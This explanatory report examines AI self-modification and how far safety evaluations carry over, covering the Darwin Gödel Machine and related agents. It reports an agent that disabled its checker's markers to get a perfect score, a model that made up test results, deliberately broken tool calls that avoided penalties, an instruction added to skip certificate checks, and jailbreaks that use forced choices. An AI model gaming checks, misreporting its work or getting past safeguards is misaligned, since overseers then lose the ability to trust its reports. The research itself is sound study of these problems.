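# Self-modification by AI systems and how far earlier safety evaluations still hold after a change

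## The parts of an AI system that can change, and what a safety evaluation vouches for

Self-modification is a change to an AI system's software, stored notes or trained model, or the training of a new model to replace it, where an AI system carries out or leads the work. Developers test AI systems for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them, and the results describe the system as it was when tested. If the system then changes, somebody has to decide whether those results still apply, which depends a good deal on which part changed.

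Most current AI products have a large language model at their centre, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. To turn a model into an agent, which can open files, run commands and work through a task in many steps, developers surround it with ordinary software, the *scaffold* or harness. The scaffold holds the standing instructions that open every session (the system prompt), the tools, the loop that feeds results back to the model, and any filters on what goes in or comes out. Many agents also have a *memory*: notes, records of past tasks or saved skills that the agent stores and reads back later. A compact way to write all this is

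$$S = (\text{weights},\ \text{scaffold},\ \text{memory})$$

Researchers divide the system in slightly different ways. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into only two parts and puts memory inside the scaffold. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the model, memory, tools and workflow separately, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds the computing environment that everything runs on. Memory deserves its own place in S because the agent usually writes it and it soon differs between users of the same product. S leaves out half-finished plans and other contents of a single task, as does Ren and colleagues' division, because the system normally discards them when the task ends.

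### One fault, five repairs

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without first running the project's tests. The agent's developers, or the agent itself, could fix this fault at any of five levels.

A *scaffold edit* adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to run tests before every submission. A *memory write* saves a similar note, which the agent reads at the start of its next session. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters, here trained on examples of properly tested patches, that works alongside the model's original weights without changing them (the section on fine-tuning gives the formula). An *in-place weight edit* continues training the model's own weights on those examples, and the model keeps its role and usually its name. For a *successor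 model*, the developer uses the examples to train a new model, which eventually replaces the old one.

The agent might behave the same on this one fault after any of the five changes, but the changes differ in almost every other way, as this rough comparison shows.

| Change | New state | Cost | Speed | Undoing it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold edit | (weights, scaffold′, memory) | A few lines of text or code | Minutes, plus testing | Restore the old file | Everyone who uses that scaffold |
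| Memory write | (weights, scaffold, memory′) | Close to nothing | During ordinary work | Delete the note, and anything that grew out of it | Usually one user or project; a team if it shares the memory |
| Adapter | (weights + adapter, scaffold, memory) | A small training run | Hours or days | Unload it | Everyone whose requests pass through it |
| In-place weight edit | (weights′, scaffold, memory) | A training run on the model itself | Hours to weeks | Go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Every product that runs on the updated weights |
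| Successor model | (new weights, usually scaffold′, perhaps the old memory) | A full training effort | Typically months | Keep the old model in service | Everyone who moves over |

Scaffold edits are easy to make, but their effects can be hard to predict. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an April 2026 edit to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The new instruction capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. Later, while investigating user complaints, engineers ran a wider range of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each line did. On one test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each lost 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. The models' weights had not changed,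 and customers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, saw no difference.

Restoring the old text was easy, but noticing that a change needs to be reversed can take much longer. Another change described in the same post contained a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and stayed in the product for about two weeks. Still, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes in favour of scaffold edits that people can read and compare instructions, memory records and code, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference between two checkpoints can take extra controlled experiments.

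Memory changes without anything like a release. By default, Claude Code saves build commands, debugging insights and user preferences as it works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, and all working copies of a repository on a machine share them. Unless users switch the feature off, each project gradually acquires its own version of S.

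Undoing a change to one part can also leave its traces in another. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a description of itself as careful and alert to uncertainty, then swapped in a description that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent built up memories under the new description while simulated users rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style: 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

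$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The experiment used only five test tasks and one family of models. It also had no condition in which the agent gathered the same memories under its original description, so the 0.68 may be due more to the users' demands for speed than to the edited description. Either way, restoring the scaffold alone did not bring back the system that Tallam started with.

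Ren and colleagues write that changes to weights tend to be slower, more expensive and global in effect, but such changes can still come quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, updates its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs test suites to look for significant regressions, and deploys the updated model if it passes.

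Version names don't reliably show which of these changes has happened. Composer 2.5 has a new version number, but Cursor built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open-source checkpoint it used for Composer 2. Cursor is separately training a full successor with SpaceXAI, a much larger model trained from scratch with ten times more total compute.

### Three kinds of safety evidence

Safety evidence is the test results and arguments a developer offers to show that a system's risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests done before release, contains examples of all the main kinds.

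*Ability evidence* covers what a system can and cannot do. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Findings that a model cannot do something are more fragile, because one success proves an ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or gave the model poor tools. A better scaffold could turn that failure into a success.

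*Propensity evidence* shows what a system tends to do when it has the choice. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. This rate could be different with other tasks, tools or instructions.

*Safeguard evidence* is about whether refusals, filters and monitoring work as intended. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way to get past the safeguards). That finding covers only the attacks that somebody tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns more generally that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

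The same system card shows why an evaluation result applies to a whole configuration, not just the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which are stricter for Fable, the version on general release. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to see what ordinary users would encounter, and each section of the card states which it used. For a test of automated influence campaigns, it used another variant without safeguards. The model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, so a refusal rate measured there would overstate how well the same weights handle such requests under a different prompt.

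One name can also cover two models. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). So anyone who tests Fable 5 on dangerous biology questions is partly testing Opus 4.8. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold as one system. For agents that keep notes, that system should also include memory, because an agent tested with an empty memory differs from one that a user has worked with for six months.

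For an evaluation $E$, the developer has the result $E(S)$ and, after a change, wants to know $E(S')$. *Transfer* is the degree to which the old result can stand in for the new one. The developer can either run the test again or argue that the change does not affect what the test measured. For a one-line prompt edit, that argument is fairly easy to make if the test measured chemical knowledge, but much harder if it measured how often the agent oversteps its permissions.

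### What self-modification adds

All of this applies to changes that people make, such as the prompt line that made Claude Code worse. But when an AI system produces the changes, they can arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. Anthropic tested its prompt line for several weeks, and a system that updates every five hours could go through about a hundred versions in three weeks. Composer is a borderline case of self-modification, since Cursor's engineers built and run the loop. Ren and colleagues count an agent as self-improving whether its behaviour supplies the material for an outside training procedure or it edits its own prompts, memory or tools directly.

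A change may also take effect without separate approval. For example, nobody signs off on each note that a coding agent leaves for itself. Designers can require approval, however. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that repairs deployed agents by rewriting a prompt, fixing a tool definition, updating a skill or fine-tuning a small model, and every proposed change has to pass an evaluation gate. The gate can admit a change, reject it as worse or leave it undecided, for instance because nobody has measured how reliable the relevant check is or because the old value is gone. If the change is left undecided, the gate records the reason for a human to read.

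Selection is a more awkward problem. A self-modifying system typically tries several changes and keeps the ones that score best. The winning score tends to overstate how good the new version is, partly because selection favours scores raised by random error. Suppose an agent tries ten edits that have no effect, and the score has independent, normally distributed random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of the ten will on average score about $1.5\sigma$ above the true value, and the best of a hundred about $2.5\sigma$. A fresh test that played no part in the choice removes this bias.

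A new test of the same kind will still miss anything its score doesn't measure. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because their pipeline discarded such examples and so never penalised them. They argue that these tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done will notice them. That seems right for tricks that annoy users, but they might be pleased by a shortcut past a permission check.

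Pu and colleagues report a similar case, an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another. The experimenters planted tasks with self-signed security certificates in the benchmark. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

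It is harder to establish how common such trade-offs are. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports that among 383 self-edits that an outside check rejected after replaying earlier cases, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour the check was there to protect. A rule that considered only the original failure would have kept all 211. The 55% is a share of rejected edits, so it does not estimate how often self-edits in general do harm. The check also probably missed some damage, because each round looked at two protected cases at most. Approving each edit separately was not enough either, since performance declined as individually approved rules accumulated. Chen and colleagues make the underlying point that evidence that an update is useful does not amount to permission to reuse it more widely.

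### Two senses of "recursive self-improvement"

People often call this recursive self-improvement, a phrase they use both for an AI system helping to build a better successor and for one editing itself. Both ideas are old. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the first to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. The clearest version of the second is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

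*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the successor sense, in which AI advances the research and development that produces better AI. "Self" refers only to the structure of the loop, so a single machine doesn't have to work on its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that includes AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Each system must help build a next one that is better at making improvements, either because it needs less work for a similar advance or because it gets further with the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next.

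For systems that edit themselves, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Pu and colleagues turn a similar idea into a definition:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad (B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

Here $h$ is the way the system does its tasks, $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, $B$ is the set of choices that govern how it learns, and $U$ is the procedure that revises those choices. $E$ is new experience (in this formula only), and $F$ is feedback. The coding agent that adds "run the tests" to its prompt has changed $h$. If it rewrites the rule that picks its training examples, it has changed $B$. It meets the definition only if it rewrites $U$, the procedure for revising such rules, and then uses the new procedure. Most of what people currently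 call self-improving does not meet the definition but can still invalidate a safety test.

The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which an AI creates a successor, from a "hard" kind, in which it edits itself. It claims that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment because the AI creates no successor. This claim holds only because the post defines the hard kind as a change that leaves memories and goals unchanged. An evaluation would have to determine whether a real edit does so. One commenter replies that the two kinds lie on a continuum, and points to Claude Code, which writes much of the code used to improve it.

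The distinction between training a successor and editing oneself still matters for safety evidence. A system that helps train its successor can remain unchanged, so its test results still apply to it, but they are at best a forecast about the new model. A system that edits itself keeps most of its parts, so evaluators can compare it before and after the change, but the version they tested is no longer the one in use.

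## A coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent repeatedly edits its own scaffold and then runs on a programming benchmark to see whether the edit helped. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the weights of the underlying models fixed, so only the scaffold changed out of the three parts of $S$. The experiment therefore measures fairly directly how far a result for a model in one scaffold holds for the same model in another.

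According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite raises expected utility before making it. Each new version would then come with a guarantee, at least for whatever the utility function covers. Zhang and colleagues dropped the demand for proof because, without restrictive assumptions about the system, nobody can prove that a change to an AI agent will help. For example, a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another. The DGM uses a benchmark score instead, which can be obtained in practice but covers only the tasks in the benchmark.

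### The loop

The DGM keeps an archive of agents that starts with one. In the main experiment, this first agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 Anthropic model, and has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and writes files. The file tool can only write whole files, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to fix one line. The DGM then runs for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

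An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has hardly tried to improve. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20% (0.047). By the time the better agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are about level. No agent's chance ever drops to zero, unless it has a perfect score and needs no improving.

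A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then proposes what to change. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the patch the parent submitted, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. From these it writes up one general improvement in the style of a GitHub issue (a request to fix or add something in a software project). The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the edited copy is the child. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent choose the changes as well as make them.

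Each child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. The archive keeps every child that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of children could still edit code. In the line leading to the best agent, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, so a search that discarded every lower-scoring child would have lost that line.

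The agents cannot edit the selection rule or the archive. But a child with better editing tools uses those tools when it becomes a parent. Zhang and colleagues therefore test on coding, assuming that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at reprogramming itself.

### What the search gained

In SWE-bench, an agent must fix real issues in the code of Python projects. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for solvability. The best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, a hand-built open-source scaffold, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model.

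The second benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in several programming languages. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, while Claude still wrote the self-edits. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set of tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the best agent's seven-point gap is probably the usual bias from picking the highest of many scores.

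A human engineer might have thought of most of the edits. Later versions could view a range of lines and replace a single piece of text. One version checks its finished patch and, if the patch is empty or touches only test files, resets the project and tries again, up to three attempts in all. Others produce several solutions and use another model call to pick the best. Some of the gain therefore comes from using more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent.

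They also ran three reduced versions of the DGM to see which parts of it mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The top-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent, for comparison | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything after it. The third row is more interesting for safety, because the agent that did the editing never improved and the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the gain therefore needed only a fixed editing agent, a benchmark and enough time, without any recursion.

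The exact differences between these versions are uncertain because the comparison seems to rest on single runs. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, which is much cheaper, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap there is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The same scaffold with other models

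Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model in each run's best agent with others that had not been used to solve that run's tasks.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
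| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this reasonably well, but the Polyglot results support it much less, since the two Claude models gained barely more than a point. Perhaps the Polyglot search mostly found ways around weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't share.

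The scaffolds also carried over to the other benchmark, though unevenly. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent from the Polyglot run. The Polyglot agent brought a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Because o1 saw the private tests during the diagnosis step, answers to particular tasks could have leaked into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, and leaked SWE-bench answers would not have helped on Polyglot.

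### What a failed test rules out

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer of the two Claude models, scored a point lower than its predecessor in the starting scaffold and 9.5 points higher in the better scaffold, though neither model's weights had changed. An evaluator who used only the starting scaffold would have wrongly concluded that the new model was no better at this work than the old one, and that neither could do about four fifths of the tasks.

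Write $J(w,h)$ for the true success rate of weights $w$ in scaffold $h$. Then

$$\max_{h\,\in\,H_{\text{tried}}} J(w,h)\;\le\;\sup_{h} J(w,h)$$

Testers can estimate the left side from the scaffolds they tried. The right side is the best that any scaffold could get out of the same weights, and a claim that "the model cannot do this" is a claim about the right side. The tests put no upper limit on the gap between them. An evaluator also can't correct for a weak scaffold by adding a standard margin, because the same kind of search produced gains of 40.5 points, 10 points and 1.2 points in the table. A finding that the model *can* do something still holds even after a later change to a worse scaffold, because anyone who has the weights can go back to the better one.

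A model that scores zero on an evaluation may score higher after its scaffold changes. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on SkillsBench, a set of tasks from many fields. The model solved none of the tasks in its initial scaffold. It solved 7.0% after another model added skill files (written procedures that the agent can load) based on its earlier attempts. This is the best result from three skill-writing models, so it may be slightly high, but choosing the best of three could not produce 7.0% if the model still had no chance of solving any task.

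The same applies to abilities that safety evaluators worry about. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used less than $36 of computing, 8 hours on an H100 graphics processor, to raise an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the baseline. That figure includes the benefit of repeated attempts, so changes to the scaffold account for only part of it. A full DGM run on SWE-bench costs about 600 times as much as those 8 hours of computing.

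Strong models can still gain from an updated scaffold on tasks they mostly fail, which are the tasks that claims of inability concern. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gained 5.8 points on SkillsBench, where it started at 25.6%. On SWE-bench it gained only 2.6 points, compared with 19.3 for the much weaker Qwen3-235B, but Opus already solved 74.2% of those tasks, and they attribute the small gain to the limited room for improvement.

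Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, give a rule for telling a fault in the scaffold from a limit of the model. If the model's reasoning finds the right fix, or the model succeeds on at least one retry, and the other runs fail because a tool rejected the patch or the scaffold dropped an earlier instruction, the scaffold is at fault. If the tools work, the relevant information stays in context, and every attempt still gets the substance wrong, the model probably lacks the ability. An evaluator who reads failed runs this way has stronger evidence that the model can't do a task than one who reports only the score, although a scaffold that supplies the missing knowledge could still overturn that conclusion.

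### A perfect score without the work

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the DGM to a different fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which sometimes writes out an imaginary tool call and result when its input grows very long. In one case, its output listed six passed tests, with timings, when it had not run anything.

To detect this, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 point for avoiding these imitations. If it had none, it could score up to 2 for using real tools in every call to the model. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, and the search ran for 150 iterations.

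Agent 96 scored 1.67, and its lineage had made genuine progress, for instance by recording tool use more carefully and removing faked calls from the output. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had replaced the markers with a log in a different format, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. The model could still fake tool calls, but the check relied on the markers and so found none. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, so a hurried reviewer might well mistake it for routine cleanup.

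The DGM used this score as a target, and a person could have used it as evidence that the agent no longer makes up test results. After the edit it was useless as evidence, because an agent would have passed the check for imitations whether it faked tool calls constantly or never. Any rule that keeps the highest-scoring agent would also have selected number 114 over number 96, which had actually reduced the problem.

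Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not. Agents could still cheat with the code hidden because the checker depended on markers in code they could edit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. In this case, the record of tool calls would also have had to come from outside the agent, for example from the program that executes the commands. Before reusing an old test on a self-modified agent, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the edits changed anything the test relies on. The DGM's archive makes this possible because it preserves every edit in order.

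Apart from this case, Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in the agents, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits. But the main search rewarded coding and nothing else. A scaffold edit that made an agent more careless about permissions would have survived if it solved one more task. (The next section deals with experiments that measure how scaffolds affect safety scores.)

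### Later systems

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses a simpler loop, in which the best agent so far always writes the next version. The loop ranks agents by a weighted sum of benchmark score (half the weight), cost and running time (a quarter each). Over 15 iterations and about $7,000 in fees, performance on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The agent ran mostly on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the DGM, with o3-mini for one helper. Both searches therefore raised scores from about 20% to about 50% with roughly the same model, though on different sets of tasks.

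The score fluctuated along the way, from 47% at iteration 9 to 27% at iteration 13, 53% at iteration 14 and 51% at the end. A score from one pass over 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so some of this is noise, and the highest of 16 scores probably slightly overstates the agent's ability. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the search produced little improvement. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, which was already good at answering them.

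Ren and colleagues describe two other self-modifying agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works. Live-SWE-Agent is difficult to evaluate because its scaffold may change during a task, and a test of the initial version does not cover the new tools or what the agent does with them.

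*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-rewriting outside the laboratory, to OpenClaw, an agent that people use through Slack, Discord and other channels. MOSS collects parts of real conversations that went badly in a batch and passes them to an outside coding agent such as Claude Code, which diagnoses the fault and edits OpenClaw's source code. MOSS then replays the failed tasks on the new version in temporary containers (isolated copies of the software). If the repair works and the user gives permission, MOSS installs the new version, and it restores the old one if the new one fails a health check. OpenClaw's average grade on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in a single cycle.

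Four tasks are very few, and the replay uses the same failures that prompted the edit, so it can confirm the repair but cannot detect damage elsewhere. The health check only checks whether the new container runs properly. MOSS also tests a different system from the one it installs. The temporary containers run without the user's stored sessions, memory and credentials, while the installed version inherits all of them. In the notation used so far, MOSS tests (weights, scaffold′, no memory) and deploys (weights, scaffold′, memory). The user's consent is a safeguard against unwanted changes, but a user who reads the plan and the code differences still has no test result for the system they are about to get.

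Weaker models may write scaffold edits about as useful as those from the strongest models, in which case controlling only the strongest would not be enough to control this kind of improvement. Lin and colleagues tested something close to this by having seven models write edits for the same set of agents. On each of three benchmarks, the gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points, and no model was best on all three. On SkillsBench, edits by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the seven, raised scores by 3.8 points, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. On one data-processing task, the two models wrote skill files with the same sequence of steps. With either file, an Opus agent solved the task, which it had otherwise got only partly right.

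The models differed much more in how well they used the edits. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill file in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus, and often ignored the instructions in the files it loaded. A scaffold edit that has almost no effect with a weak model may therefore have a large effect once a stronger model replaces it, and testing the edit with the weak model would not reveal this.

Robeyns and colleagues, however, say that improving their agent takes a powerful model because the job is long and complicated. Both claims may be true. Lin and colleagues allowed edits only to skills, prompts and memories, which are mostly written advice, whereas the DGM and the agent of Robeyns and colleagues rewrite working code, and a mistake in that code can leave an agent unable to edit anything. Neither experiment tested whether a small model could keep such a loop going for 80 iterations.

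## The same models in different scaffolds: a test of safety scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment measured how much a new scaffold adds to a model's ability, but not whether the model stays as safe. David Gringras of Harvard University tested this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, published in March 2026 and revised in October. He put the same questions to six models, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. Each model's weights stayed the same, so differences in its scores come from the scaffolds and the prompts inside them.

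### The experiment

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias. Each question describes people from different groups, and if the passage doesn't settle who did what, the right answer is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA offers common misconceptions as wrong answers.
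- In the sycophancy test, a user expresses some views and asks for the model's opinion. The model passes if it doesn't just side with the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, contain 375 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 125 harmful ones. The model should answer the harmless prompts and refuse the harmful ones.

All the benchmarks except XSTest and OR-Bench are multiple-choice. Testing 2,617 questions across six models and four conditions produced 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy questions in place of Gemini 3 Pro, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

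He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because its result is striking. The plan also said that a difference of less than 2 percentage points in either direction would count as negligible. He lists his departures from the plan, which include adding Mistral Large 2 and changing the statistical model.

The *ReAct* scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question. In the *critic* scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second copy of the model checks it for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once. The *map-reduce* scaffold splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate model call, and combines the answers in a final call.

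This table shows the change from direct access in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All answers pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

With map-reduce, the pooled share of safe answers fell from 75.9% to 68.6%. That is 7.3 extra failures per 100 questions, or one extra failure in about 14:

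$$\frac{1}{0.759-0.686}=\frac{1}{0.073}\approx 14$$

Medical researchers call this the number needed to harm. Here it is a net figure, since map-reduce also corrects some answers that the model gets wrong when asked directly, and it depends heavily on the mix of questions. On TruthfulQA alone, map-reduce adds one failure in about 5 questions, while on XSTest and OR-Bench it reduces failures. If the four benchmarks counted equally, rather than in proportion to their size, the loss would be about 5.2 points, or one extra failure in 19. A developer therefore can't apply "one in 14" to a product whose users ask a different mix of questions.

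### Why map-reduce lowers the score

When map-reduce splits up a question, the sub-questions usually omit the answer options. Suppose a question asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum and offers four answers. One worker might be asked about digestion and another about the ingredients of gum, and each writes a reasonable paragraph. The final call receives the original question with its options, but the paragraphs it uses to choose an answer were written without them.

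Gringras recorded 150 such runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts for the splitting step (some of the questions had no options), but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

He then put the options back into every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. The share of the loss that it recovered was

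$$\frac{186-157}{189-157}=0.91$$

DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss in four models, although the added instruction may have helped too. The estimates are also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2.

### Changes in measurement and changes in behaviour

People rarely attach lettered options to their requests, so this fault would mostly disappear in ordinary use. A map-reduce agent could lose other parts of a request in the same way, such as the detail that shows the request is harmful, but the 7.3 points don't measure that.

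Question format affects safety scores even when no scaffold drops anything. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on five models.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

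Some of these gaps of about 5 to 20 points may come from the scoring, because a program matched the letters of the multiple-choice answers, whereas another AI model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps are therefore not evidence that the models were safer in one format. Oddly, open-ended questions raised the scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while removing the options from map-reduce workers lowered them. This may be because the final map-reduce call still has to pick a letter.

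Scoring programs can also introduce errors. In a side test of popular agent frameworks, one program searched replies for a single capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" as an answer option. Two frameworks' scores differed by 48 points, but the gap shrank to 15 after Gringras fixed the program.

A test's format can change what a model does as well as how testers score it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 models consistently refused open-ended harmful requests, but rewriting the same requests as forced choices got past the refusals. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge may therefore be good evidence of what a model is able to do, because refusals don't get in the way, but poor evidence that it would refuse harmful requests in conversation.

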